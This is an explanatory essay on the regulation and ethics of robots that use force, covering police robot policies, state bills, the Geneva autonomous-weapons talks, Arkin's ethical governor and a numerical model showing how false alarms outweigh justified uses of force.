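The regulation also covers physical and digital changes made to a machine after its sale. Anyone who makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan for takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine therefore needs significant new protection. A manufacturer that plans for monthly updates in its original assessment may not have to repeat the assessment each time.

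The EU's AI Act adds further requirements, and Perlo and colleagues call the overlap between the two laws confusing. They recommend compulsory testing and certification for embodied AI. Neither would help much if the tests included too few trials to detect the failures that matter, so a certificate should list the number of trials the robot passed, the test conditions and the software version.

### Does anyone have to test police robots?

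The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines built specially for the military or the police. It might cover a security company's guard robot, though probably not the launcher. It would not cover an otherwise identical robot built for a police force.

In the United States, no federal law requires an independent safety test before a police department uses an armed robot. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has developed standard tests of how well bomb-disposal and rescue robots climb stairs, cross rubble and handle objects. These tests are voluntary, and they don't measure whether a robot would use force on the wrong person.

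The United Nations' 1990 *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* state that governments should carefully evaluate "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" to protect uninvolved people. The principles are not binding and do not specify what the evaluation should involve.

Britain has one of the more thorough procedures for testing less-lethal weapons. Before police receive a new type, government scientists test it and an independent medical committee advises on the injuries it could cause. The home secretary then decides whether to authorise it. Britain developed this procedure for weapons that a trained officer aims and fires, so to apply it to a robot, the scientists would also have to test the software that recognises people, and repeat those tests after updates.

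Even a strict approval procedure can miss an improvised weapon. The Dallas police attached explosives to their bomb-disposal robot during the standoff, so nobody could have tested the combination in advance.

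## What do laws and company promises forbid today?

The Constitution requires American police to use only reasonable force, whether they use a robot or a gun. A grand jury found the 2016 Dallas killing justified, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*. Rules specific to robots come mostly from cities and police departments, though Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told Governing that most departments have none.

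### San Francisco's week of armed robots

A California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires police to get their local government's approval for military-style equipment and to submit a policy on how they will use it. The law made San Francisco write its first policy on using force with robots, though its police had owned bomb-disposal robots since 2010. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's elected Board of Supervisors, proposed a sentence that would have barred officers from using robots as force against anyone. The police crossed it out, and their version allowed robots as a deadly force option only when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other force option.

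EFF, a digital rights advocacy group, called this "a spectacularly dangerous idea". It predicted that police would gradually extend an exception for extreme cases to everyday ones, as they had done with surveillance drones.

On 29 November 2022, the board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. The supervisors had tightened the wording that night, according to *San Francisco will allow police to use robots with deadly force* (Wessling, 2022). Before using the robot, officers would have to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude without trying them that they would not work. Only the police chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise its use.

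The San Francisco Police Department said it had no plans to attach guns to its robots. Its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) described a robot carrying an explosive charge to break into a building where an armed or violent person was hiding, and to incapacitate or disorient that person. The department classed this as "intermediate" force, or one level higher if it caused serious injury or death, so an officer would learn the level of force only after the explosion.

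Mayor London Breed's office defended the policy as a good balance between protecting lives and preventing misuse. It argued that the city had to let police use technology that could help stop someone who was hurting innocent people. Other supporters pointed out that officers often shoot because they fear for their lives, so sending a robot might lead to fewer deaths. That is a good argument for sending a robot, but an unarmed robot would also keep officers out of danger.

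Opponents said the city's police were already too aggressive towards poor and minority residents. Some people in the robot industry were unhappy too. Aaron Prather, who later led the IEEE study group on humanoids, complained that the decision would turn the public against robots in general, even though a human would control the machine.

Protesters gathered outside City Hall on 5 December, and most comments the board received condemned the policy. The next day, the supervisors reversed their vote and sent the policy back to a committee (Grimes, 2022, *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Halts Lethal Robot Policy*). The new wording barred robots from using deadly force. EFF describes San Francisco as the first city to adopt such a ban.

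The ban does not mention pepper spray, rubber bullets or electric shocks, and it applies to ground robots but not to drones. *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026) reported that the city's police have expanded their use of drones beyond what their written policy covers, and that the department has proposed a new policy. It is debatable whether the ban covers an explosive charge meant only to disorient someone, since the department counted such a charge as deadly only if it turned out to be.

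### Oakland and New York City

Officials in Oakland discussed attaching a shotgun to a four-wheeled robot, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. The police department dropped the idea in 2022 after it became public.

New York City's police have a stricter written rule than San Francisco's. The NYPD policy *Remote Controlled Robots* (4 February 2026) covers three kinds of ground robot, including a 70-pound robot dog made by Boston Dynamics. An officer at the scene steers each robot by hand, and none carries a weapon. Officers may not use the robots for crowd control, routine patrols or immobilising a suspect. They also may not use them as weapons or to cause harm intentionally, which rules out rubber bullets as well as bombs.

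The clause about weapons appears in a list of unsafe uses that also includes climbing on the robot and using it for health care. The department may have copied it from a manufacturer's manual. More importantly, the police wrote the policy themselves and can rewrite it. City law requires them to publish any new use, but they could meet that requirement by publishing a plan to arm the robots. A 2021 bill would have banned armed police robots by city law, and Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model for other places.

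### What the Massachusetts bill would ban

A police chief can't rewrite a state law. Massachusetts is the state closest to passing one on robots that use force. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, worked on the first version in 2023 with legislators and Boston Dynamics, which is based in the state. That version would have fined offenders $5,000 to $25,000.

The current version is much harsher. The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would require at least 18 months in prison for anyone who knowingly makes, sells, owns or operates a robot fitted with a weapon. It defines a weapon as any device designed to threaten, injure, incapacitate or kill a person, explicitly including chemical irritants and projectiles such as rubber bullets. The owner of the warehouse yard therefore could not legally keep the guard robot's launcher.

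Another clause, which applies to robots without weapons, bars private citizens and officials from using a robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain a person. Victims could sue. A guard robot could still tell a man at a fence to stop, but it could not hold him against the fence until the police came.

The bill exempts the US military, the state's National Guard and defence companies working under military contracts. The state's attorney general could also grant waivers for education, for entertainment and for research on preventing people from arming robots.

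Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) reported that police could still use armed robots against imminent threats, but the bill's text is narrower. Police may use an armed robot to destroy property if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may also use one to dispose of explosives and for related training. No exemption allows them to attack a person, so the Dallas killing would have been illegal under this bill. The distinction could be hard to apply, because an explosion that destroys a door can also injure someone behind it.

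The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, and it went to the Senate's budget committee the next day. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) listed no further action as of 2 September. The delay is a bad sign for the bill, which the law firm Mintz had warned in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) would probably have to pass before the formal session ended on 31 July. Legislators can still pass bills in informal sessions, but a single objection can usually stop a bill.

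### New York State, California and the police exception

New York State's Responsible Robotics Act, which legislators presented in March 2025, resembles the Massachusetts bill but would set fines of $25,000 to $100,000. It would also let police use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when they see an imminent threat to life. In July 2026, Mintz still listed New York among the states that had proposed such laws but not passed them. According to Governing, a separate New York bill would go further by prohibiting police robots that "may potentially cause injury", even if they carry no weapon. That could cover almost any robot heavy enough to be useful, since a 70-pound machine can injure someone if it falls down a flight of stairs.

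California came closest to a ban without an exception for police. Assembly Bill 2681 would have made it an offence to make, sell or operate a robot with a weapon. Both chambers passed it unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that police sometimes use remote-controlled robots "to deploy less-lethal force" against an armed suspect barricaded in a building, either to drive him out or to protect officers (Police Magazine, 2024). Legislators then tried a narrower bill on consumer robots, which passed a state Senate committee in April 2025. *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police* (Daily Journal, 2025) reported that they were still arguing over the police exception.

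An incident in Lubbock, Texas, earlier in 2024 shows both the appeal and the weakness of Newsom's argument. Police sent in a robot that sprayed tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. Without the robot, an officer might have had to approach the room. But when the man ran out, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down, Governing reported. An operator with only a camera and perhaps a microphone can't feel a suspect struggling to breathe, as an officer kneeling on him can. The Massachusetts bill would prohibit both the gas and the pinning.

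North Dakota passed a law on police drones in 2015. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, the bill originally banned all armed drones, but a lobbyist friendly to police and the drone industry secured a late change that allowed "less lethal" weapons.

| Measure | Status | Deadly force by police | Less-lethal force by police |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco policy, 2022 | adopted | banned for ground robots | not banned |
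| New York City police policy, 2026 | in force | banned for ground robots | banned for ground robots |
| North Dakota law, 2015 | in force | banned for drones | allowed for drones |
| Massachusetts bill, 2026 | stalled in the Senate | banned | banned |
| California bill, 2024 | vetoed | banned | banned |

### A moratorium instead of a permanent ban

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, recommends that police not use robots for force for now, and that whether to allow it be decided later. Its *Police Robots*, a model policy for ground robots and drones, would prohibit police from fitting a robot with a weapon for use against people. It would also prohibit them from using an unarmed robot to threaten anyone physically or in a way likely to injure someone.

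The Policing Project's first reason is that American police have too little oversight and too much legal protection when they do wrong, so a department that misused an armed robot might face few consequences. Its second is that there is too little research on how such robots affect people. Opponents of armed robots fear, for example, that officers will use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone in front of them. Supporters expect the opposite, because an officer at a safe distance could use an irritant where he might otherwise have drawn a gun. No study has settled which effect is larger.

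During the moratorium, a task force would review the products on the market and set standards for their safety, accuracy and accountability. It would also consult the communities most likely to encounter the robots, and propose changes to the law that shields officers from lawsuits. Max Isaacs, who directs the centre's technology work, told Governing that arming a robot might sometimes be appropriate, but that the evidence is lacking.

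The Policing Project also tries to persuade people who want armed robots. It argues that if a department arms one without rules and hurts a bystander, the public may turn against all police robots, including those that search for survivors. San Francisco's experience supports this, since a week of publicity there reversed an 8 to 3 vote.

However, a moratorium would limit the evidence available to the task force. If no American police force uses armed robots, the task force will have to rely on experience from other countries and on experiments with volunteers who know they are safe. It might never collect enough evidence to satisfy both sides, and a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

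The model policy also limits physical contact that police don't intend as force. A robot should not deliberately touch a person without consent or block their way, except to protect them during a rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. If police owned the guard robot, it could block the entrance to a burning warehouse but not the gate a suspected burglar was running towards.

EFF's *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) proposes a law, with no time limit, that bans both deadly and less-lethal force by drones and ground robots. It also asks cities not to buy armed machines and to restrict general-purpose ones from causing harm. An auditor can enforce the purchasing rule by reading purchase records. But that rule would not have prevented the Dallas killing, because the police there had bought an unarmed robot.

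### What robot makers have promised

In October 2022 Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to arm such robots themselves or help others to do so, to review customers' plans where possible, and to look for technical features that could reduce the risk. The letter did not object to existing weapons that governments use for defence or law enforcement.

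After signing, Boston Dynamics helped to write the Massachusetts bill and testified for it in July 2025. Its terms of sale forbid customers to arm its robots, and the ACLU of Florida reports that it threatens to revoke the licence of anyone who does. The company also has a commercial interest in keeping its robots unarmed, because it sells them for inspecting factories and would lose customers if people associated them with shootings. In 2023 its policy chief, Brendan Schulman, said that makeshift attempts to arm robots threaten public trust in the technology.

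Unitree's record is harder to judge. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on an exercise in Cambodia using a robot dog that carried a rifle and resembled a Unitree model. Unitree has denied selling robots to the Chinese military. That could be true even if the robot was a Unitree, because an army can buy one from a dealer. The humanoid that shot its presenter with a BB gun was probably made by Unitree, and the company's promise did not stop the buyer from arming it.

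The letter also does not bind companies that never signed it. Ghost Robotics, which makes a competing robot dog, has built a rifle-carrying version for the military. Foundation, the maker of the Phantom humanoid, started two years after the letter and advertises that its robots can handle weapons.

In June 2022, Axon, the maker of Taser electric-shock weapons, announced a Taser-armed drone for stopping school shootings. Several members of the company's AI ethics board resigned, and Axon paused the project. The company can resume work whenever it likes.

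Skydio, which supplies many American police forces with drones, has moved in the other direction. In June 2026 a podcast host asked its chief executive, Adam Bry, about the impression that the company would stop the military from arming its drones. Bry said some of Skydio's earlier statements had been wrong. He argued that it is easy to sit in a Silicon Valley office, assume you understand the technology and ban a use because it "seems evil or bad", and he called this approach "ultimately misguided".

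Bry has a point, since a Ukrainian officer knows far better than a Californian manager what soldiers at the front need. But his argument is about who should set the limits, not whether limits should exist. EFF agrees with him that companies shouldn't decide, and concludes that legislators should. EFF also infers from his remarks that Skydio will not restrict any of its customers. That goes further than what he said, because he was asked about the military and might answer differently about a city's police.

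A smaller company, Campus Guardian Angel, has taken up the idea Axon dropped. Its drones are meant to swarm around a school shooter, distract him, crash into him and spray him with irritant. The company planned trials in schools in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026, according to EFF, but it is unclear whether they took place. EFF objects that the drones could injure bystanders or someone trying to help. A shooter who aims at a small, fast drone might also hit the pupils fleeing behind it.

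American drone companies face one federal limit that makers of ground robots do not. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration permits it. The law defines a dangerous weapon as one that can readily cause death or serious injury. Pepper spray may not meet that definition, so the law might not cover the kind of drone that companies are now trying to sell to schools.

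### The Geneva conference of November 2026

None of these police rules and state bills would restrict an army at war. The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

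The members began their review conference, held about every five years, in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026) noted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had just voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject.

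Support for a binding treaty was lower than that vote suggests. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the campaign's count from the conference. That count includes states that were merely open to negotiating a binding treaty, according to JURIST, a legal news service. Even so, 98 is about three-quarters of the number of states in the convention.

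The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper, it had written that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's objection to the rules of procedure also forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story that The News International carried.

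Russia is right that the existing law applies. An army may not deliberately attack civilians or soldiers who have surrendered, whether it uses a rifle or a robot. But the law does not settle how much a commander must know before activating a weapon that will choose its own targets. Suppose a commander releases such a drone over a trench that contains only enemy soldiers, and ten minutes later two of them put up their hands. The law protects the two men, but it doesn't explicitly require that the drone can recognise their surrender or that the commander keeps watching. Supporters of a treaty want a rule for this situation.

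The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. In 2027 and 2028 a group of government experts will "elaborate an international instrument". The states will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the draft is finished. The chair, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, presented this as a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

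The mandate commits the experts to writing a text, but the states that blocked binding rules in 2026 will be able to block them again in 2028. Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments to prepare for negotiations outside the convention. Governments banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through such negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of a new one too.

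### The Red Cross position on weapons aimed at people

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand and predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or missiles, and only for a limited time, in a limited area and where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

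Under these rules, a ship could have a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but a sentry gun that automatically shoots at people would be illegal. Remote-controlled robots like those in Ukraine would remain legal as long as an operator chose each target. The Kargu-2 would also be legal if an operator pressed the button, which its maker says is required, but using it to hunt soldiers without an operator would be illegal.

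The Red Cross proposes a stricter rule for people partly because their legal status can change in a second. A soldier stops being a lawful target when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and software may fail to notice, whereas a tank usually remains a target until someone destroys or captures it. The organisation also objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine, so the ban would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

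After the conference, the Red Cross said it "regrets" the failure to agree on immediate negotiations for a binding treaty, JURIST reported. It also repeated its demand for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. That phrase could become as troublesome as "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 unless a treaty also specifies what the human must see and be able to do.

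### Cases that no specific rule covers

Almost none of these rules cover the guard robot in the warehouse yard. The policies in San Francisco and New York bind only the police, a treaty from Geneva would bind only states at war, and the open letter binds only six companies. In most American states, the owner of the yard therefore faces only general laws, such as those on assault, negligence and the possession of irritant sprays. The deaf employee can sue if the robot blinds him for an afternoon, and a prosecutor may bring charges if someone acted recklessly. But no law written for robots would have required the owner to fit an interlock beforehand.

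The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, but it lets police use them. Police in a city without a robot policy could therefore send the guard robot to spray its irritant at a crowd, even though an army could not lawfully send it to spray enemy soldiers in a trench.

Crowds also have no treaty that specifically protects them from fully autonomous weapons. The convention under negotiation in Geneva does not apply to riots and similar disturbances. Even if states agree on a strict protocol in 2028, a government could still deploy autonomous weapons on its own streets, subject to its domestic law and general human rights law. United Nations police standards would weigh against such weapons, but they are not binding.

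Another gap is that even the Massachusetts bill might not cover robots that pick up weapons. The bill applies to a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon", and a court would have to decide whether a humanoid holding a pistol is "equipped" with it. A kitchen knife would fall outside the bill's definition of a weapon because its makers design it for food, not for injuring people. The owner must also have acted knowingly, and a robot can't itself commit an offence. If a household robot took a gun from a drawer because its AI model had misinterpreted an instruction, the owner would not have committed this offence.

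The manufacturer would not have broken the bill's weapons ban either, since it sold the robot without a weapon. The ban forbids people to arm robots, but it does not require companies to build robots that cannot use a weapon. A company may therefore sell a humanoid that has hands strong enough to fire a pistol and no filter that recognises one. It may simply ask the customer, in the terms of sale, not to use the robot that way.

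## Should robots be barred from violence outright, or allowed to judge?

Few laws tell a company whether its robots may use force on people, so the company usually decides. It can rule force out with a hard limit, such as by building the robot without a weapon or the wiring for one. It can also leave each decision to a human operator, or let the robot's software judge when force is justified. Most arguments about this choice come from debates over police and soldiers, and not all of them apply to a guard robot in a warehouse yard.

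### No life to defend

Police officers who shoot someone usually say they were defending themselves or others. Peter Asaro, who studies robot ethics at the New School in New York, objects that "a robot has no right to self-defense" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*).

Under American law, police may use deadly force against a suspect who threatens serious physical harm to an officer or others. Courts judge the decision from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, and they excuse many mistakes because officers must decide in a split second under stress. A machine feels no fear or anger, so Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, asks whether the law should allow it to use force in fewer situations than a human officer. Joh concludes that if the law treats a robot as mere property, the robot should not be allowed to defend itself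 against a person at all.

That conclusion suits the guard robot well. If a burglar kicks it, it can film him and roll away, and at worst its owner has to pay for repairs. Joh is less certain about police robots, and suggests that a human might authorise proportionate, non-lethal force to stop someone from destroying one.

However, the law also lets police use force to protect other people, and a robot with no life of its own to defend may be the only thing near someone who is about to be killed. San Francisco's mayor relied on this point when she defended armed police robots. A ban is hardest to defend when an attacker has pinned the night watchman to the ground and the nearest human help is five minutes away. An unarmed robot can sound an alarm, shine a light in the attacker's eyes and call the police, but he may carry on.

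The self-defence argument therefore supports barring robots from using force to protect themselves, but not a complete ban. Even this narrower rule would change a lot, because it removes the most common excuse for shooting too early.

### Who would answer for a wrongful killing?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons because nobody could fairly be held responsible for their crimes. The programmers can't foresee every choice the weapon makes, and they may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly. The commander who sent it out did not pick the target. The weapon itself can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for each death.

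Critics reply that people can accept responsibility in advance. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it sometimes attacks civilians has chosen to put them at risk, much as the owner of a dangerous dog puts the neighbours at risk. Legislators could also make the owner or manufacturer pay for any wrongful injury, even if no one was careless. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood considers the published counterarguments to Sparrow compelling.

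These replies work better for compensation than for blame. If the guard robot blinds the deaf employee, a strict liability law would get his medical bills paid. But if every engineer followed good practice and the owner followed the manual, a prosecutor would probably have nobody to charge. Whether that is intolerable depends on how much it matters to punish someone. People already accept it when a well-maintained lift kills a passenger, but many find the comparison unsatisfying because a lift does not choose its victims.

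### Death by machine judgement

Some opponents would object to autonomous killing even if the machines made no mistakes. They argue that a machine can't grasp the value of a person's life, so letting software weigh it treats the person as an object. Someone facing a soldier can also plead with him, and the soldier can refuse to fire. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* notes that many critics are morally outraged at letting machines decide whether to use lethal force, and it calls for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons.

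Wood points out that this objection rests on moral intuitions that not everybody shares. Artillery shells and landmines don't consider their victims' humanity either. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, the civilians who survived would have good reason to prefer them. A human decision doesn't guarantee respect, either. Isaacs and colleagues quote a military drone pilot who compared the job to a video game and said, "It can get a little bloodthirsty."

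The disagreement is hard to resolve because it doesn't depend on evidence about error rates. People who accept the dignity argument would still object to a robot that had performed perfectly in a million trials, and the argument won't persuade anyone who only counts deaths. The dignity argument is strongest against killing, and it seems strained as an objection to a robot that sprays irritant at a man who is beating someone with a crowbar.

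### Could robots be more restrained than people?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case for letting machines judge. He argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it could wait to be shot at before firing. He also argues that it may have better sensors than a soldier and that it has no emotions to cloud its decisions.

Emotions contribute to crimes in war. Wood cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which 4% of soldiers and 7% of marines admitted harming non-combatants unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

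A robot could also take risks to find out more. A soldier who isn't sure whether a boy is holding a real gun or a toy can't reasonably be expected to walk up and look. A robot can move closer because losing it matters much less. The guard robot could roll from nine metres to three and get a far better picture of the object in the man's hand.

Wood accepts all of these claims for the sake of argument and draws the opposite conclusion. If a robot can aim better than any human, approach its target and risk its own destruction, it should seldom need to kill to stop someone. The laws of war forbid weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", so Wood argues that a robot this capable would break the law by killing. Wood does not object to autonomous weapons that only disable people.

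This argument is weaker against an attacker who is about to set off a bomb, since no less-lethal weapon reliably stops every person immediately. But it is still a problem for supporters of lethal robots, because the more capable they say the robots will be, the less reason there is to let them kill. If the robots turn out to be less capable than that, they can't be trusted to choose their targets.

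### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin also tried to build the restraint he described. In 2009 he and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented a prototype of the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Whenever the weapon's planner proposes a lethal attack, this safety filter goes through the following steps:

1. It turns the sensor data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted attack zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The perception software must also report how certain it is about the target, and the governor blocks the attack if the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission.
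2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions, taken from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether an order requires the attack. If there is no such order, it blocks the attack even though nothing forbids it.
4. It searches through the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would stop the target with the least harm to bystanders and buildings.
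5. It compares the remaining harm with the military importance of the target, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a target of importance 1, it permits no harm to bystanders. At 5, it permits a high level.

If the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason so that the planner or a human can look for another way. Changing the rules that come from the laws of war requires two-key permission, while the rules for a particular mission are easier to change.

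The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the planner ordered an attack. The governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another test, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected the positions from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the flats, then approved an attack from one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. The team invented the figures for the weapons and for acceptable harm for the demonstration.

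The logic is clear, and a lawyer could inspect the rules one by one. But the governor depends on accurate identification of targets, which Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged was a major assumption of their research. They expected others to make it possible eventually. In the simulation, the drone had already identified the soldiers correctly before the governor started.

The certainty threshold helps only if the software's certainty scores match how often it is right. If it labels the deaf employee's phone a crowbar with 97% certainty, a threshold of 95% will let the mistake through. The governor must also treat an enemy who surrenders as a non-combatant and tell friendly forces to take him prisoner. That is the right rule, but it would not have saved the Russians with the cardboard sign unless the software could recognise what the sign meant.

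Police work may be even harder to turn into rules for a robot. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, accepts that a robot might learn to recognise raised hands, but argues that other parts of the legal rules on force are much subtler. He therefore asks researchers to stop designing any robot that uses violent or lethal force against people, and to consider laws against such robots.

It is unclear whether any army has used Arkin's design. When Hyman, a science writer, asked whether the US Defense Department planned to use it, Arkin said that researchers hand in a finished project and get little or no feedback.

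### A thousand false alarms for ten attackers

Even very accurate perception may not be enough, because attackers are rare. Suppose guard robots confront people 100,000 times, and force would be justified in 10 of those confrontations. Suppose the robots also correctly identify 99% of attackers and 99% of harmless people.

Suppose robots judge 100,000 cases, force is justified in 10 of them, and the robots are right 99% of the time. They will use force in nearly all 10 justified cases, but they will also use it in 1% of the other 99,990, against about 1,000 harmless people. About 99 of every 100 people they hurt will be harmless.

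A general condition makes it possible to check other numbers. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the share of confrontations in which force is justified.
- *h* is the chance that the robot uses force when it is justified.
- *S* is the average harm that a justified use of force prevents.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, meaning the chance that the robot uses force on a harmless person.
- *K* is the average harm that a wrongful use of force causes.

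In an average confrontation, allowing the robot to use force prevents *p* × *h* × *S* of harm. It also causes (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K* of harm to innocent people. A ban gives up the benefit and avoids the cost, so it does less harm overall when

*p h S* < (1 − *p*) *f K*

In the example, *p* is 0.0001, *h* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01, so the condition becomes *S* < 101 *K*. The ban is better unless a justified use of force prevents more than 101 times as much harm as a wrongful one causes.

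If the robots carry guns, a ban is clearly the better choice. A justified shot might save one life, or a few, while a wrongful shot might take one. To break even with *S* equal to *K*, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 trials on harmless people without a single false alarm.

The result is less obvious for irritant spray, because some people would let 101 innocent people suffer burning eyes to save one life. But *S* includes only the harm that the spray prevents and nothing else would have. In many of the ten cases, the alarm might have scared the attacker off, or the spray might have missed or failed to stop him. If the spray saves a life in only one of 20 justified uses, about 2,000 people are wrongly sprayed for each life saved, and a few of them might have asthma or run into traffic.

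### How do people compare?

If a company bans its robots from using force, it may hire an armed guard instead. The robot should then be compared with the guard, who also makes mistakes.

The Surgeon General's figures count soldiers who ever harmed someone, so they don't show how often people make mistakes per encounter. American police statistics give a rough idea. In 2018 about 61.5 million people had contact with the police, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, and police shot about 1,000 people dead. Even if all those shootings were wrong, that is fewer than two wrongful deaths per 100,000 people. An armed robot with a false-alarm rate of 1% would shoot about 1,000 of the same number. Most police contacts, such as traffic stops, are harmless, as are almost all the confrontations in the example.

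Police look much less restrained if lesser force is included. In the same survey, about 2% of people who had contact with the police, or about 2,000 per 100,000, said an officer had threatened or used force against them. The figure doesn't show how many of those cases were justified, but it suggests that a robot that wrongly sprayed 1,000 people might not be much worse than some police forces. This supports Arkin's claim that people set a low standard, but it is a poor reason to build a machine that only just meets that standard.

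### Changing the numbers

Some designs would do much better than the original example. The table gives the results for 100,000 confrontations in each case, and its last column gives the value of *S* above which allowing force does less harm than a ban.

| Case | Justified uses of force | Wrongful uses of force | Break-even value of *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.9 | 1,000 | 101 *K* |
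| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 9.9 | 100 | 10 *K* |
| Robot waits for better evidence | 5 | 10 | 2 *K* |
| A human approves each use | 8.9 | 50 | 5.6 *K* |
| Force justified in 10,000 cases, not 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 0.09 *K* |

The robot that waits is Arkin's ideal. It is assumed to cut false alarms to 0.01%, but it acts too late or not at all in half of the cases where force is justified. This trade-off is easier to accept for a robot, which can risk being hit first, than for a frightened guard. The watchman, who can't take that risk, might judge the trade-off differently.

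The row on human approval assumes that the operator rejects 95% of the false alarms and wrongly rejects 10% of the justified requests. This is plausible only if the operator has independent information. Isaacs and colleagues describe a case in Chula Vista, California, where police received a report of a man waving a gun. A drone operator saw on video that the gun was actually a lighter and told the officers who were on their way. An operator who sees only the word "crowbar" and a blurred picture might reject only half of the false alarms, leaving 500 innocent people hurt. Joh warns that a human "in the loop" may mean little if that person can't understand how the robot reached its conclusion.

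The operator would also face about 100 false alarms for every real one. After a week of rejecting requests, he might reject the real one without looking closely, or approve every request if an impatient manager had kept overruling him.

The last row makes the biggest difference. If a robot goes only where witnesses have already reported an attack, force may be justified in one case out of ten instead of one in 10,000. Even a robot with a 1% false-alarm rate could then do more good than harm. But people would already have done most of the judging by deciding where to send it.

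That favourable number may not last. Asaro notes that American police set up SWAT teams, their heavily armed special units, for bank robberies and armed riots, but now use them mainly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. If a police department bought robots for hostage-takings and then sent them to ordinary arrests, *p* would fall and the share of wrongful injuries would rise, even if the robots worked as before.

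The condition also leaves some things out. It counts injuring an innocent person as no worse than failing to prevent an equal injury, and many people would disagree. It doesn't account for burglars who grow bolder once they learn that the robot can't use force against them. And it uses averages, although one bad software update could make every robot in a fleet misjudge the same kind of person at the same time.

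### Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's stories contain the most familiar objection to fixed rules for robots. GCN's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) sums up his Three Laws as requiring a robot not to hurt humans, to obey them unless they order it to harm someone else, and to protect itself except when humans need saving. Most of the stories are about how these sensible-sounding laws go wrong.

In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The robot was expensive, so it was built with an unusually strong instinct for self-preservation. The weak order and the strong instinct balance at a certain distance from the pool, so the robot circles it while the men's protection from the heat fails. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep dragging scientists away from mild radiation that is harmless for short periods. Management responds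 by weakening the First Law in some robots, which makes them dangerous.

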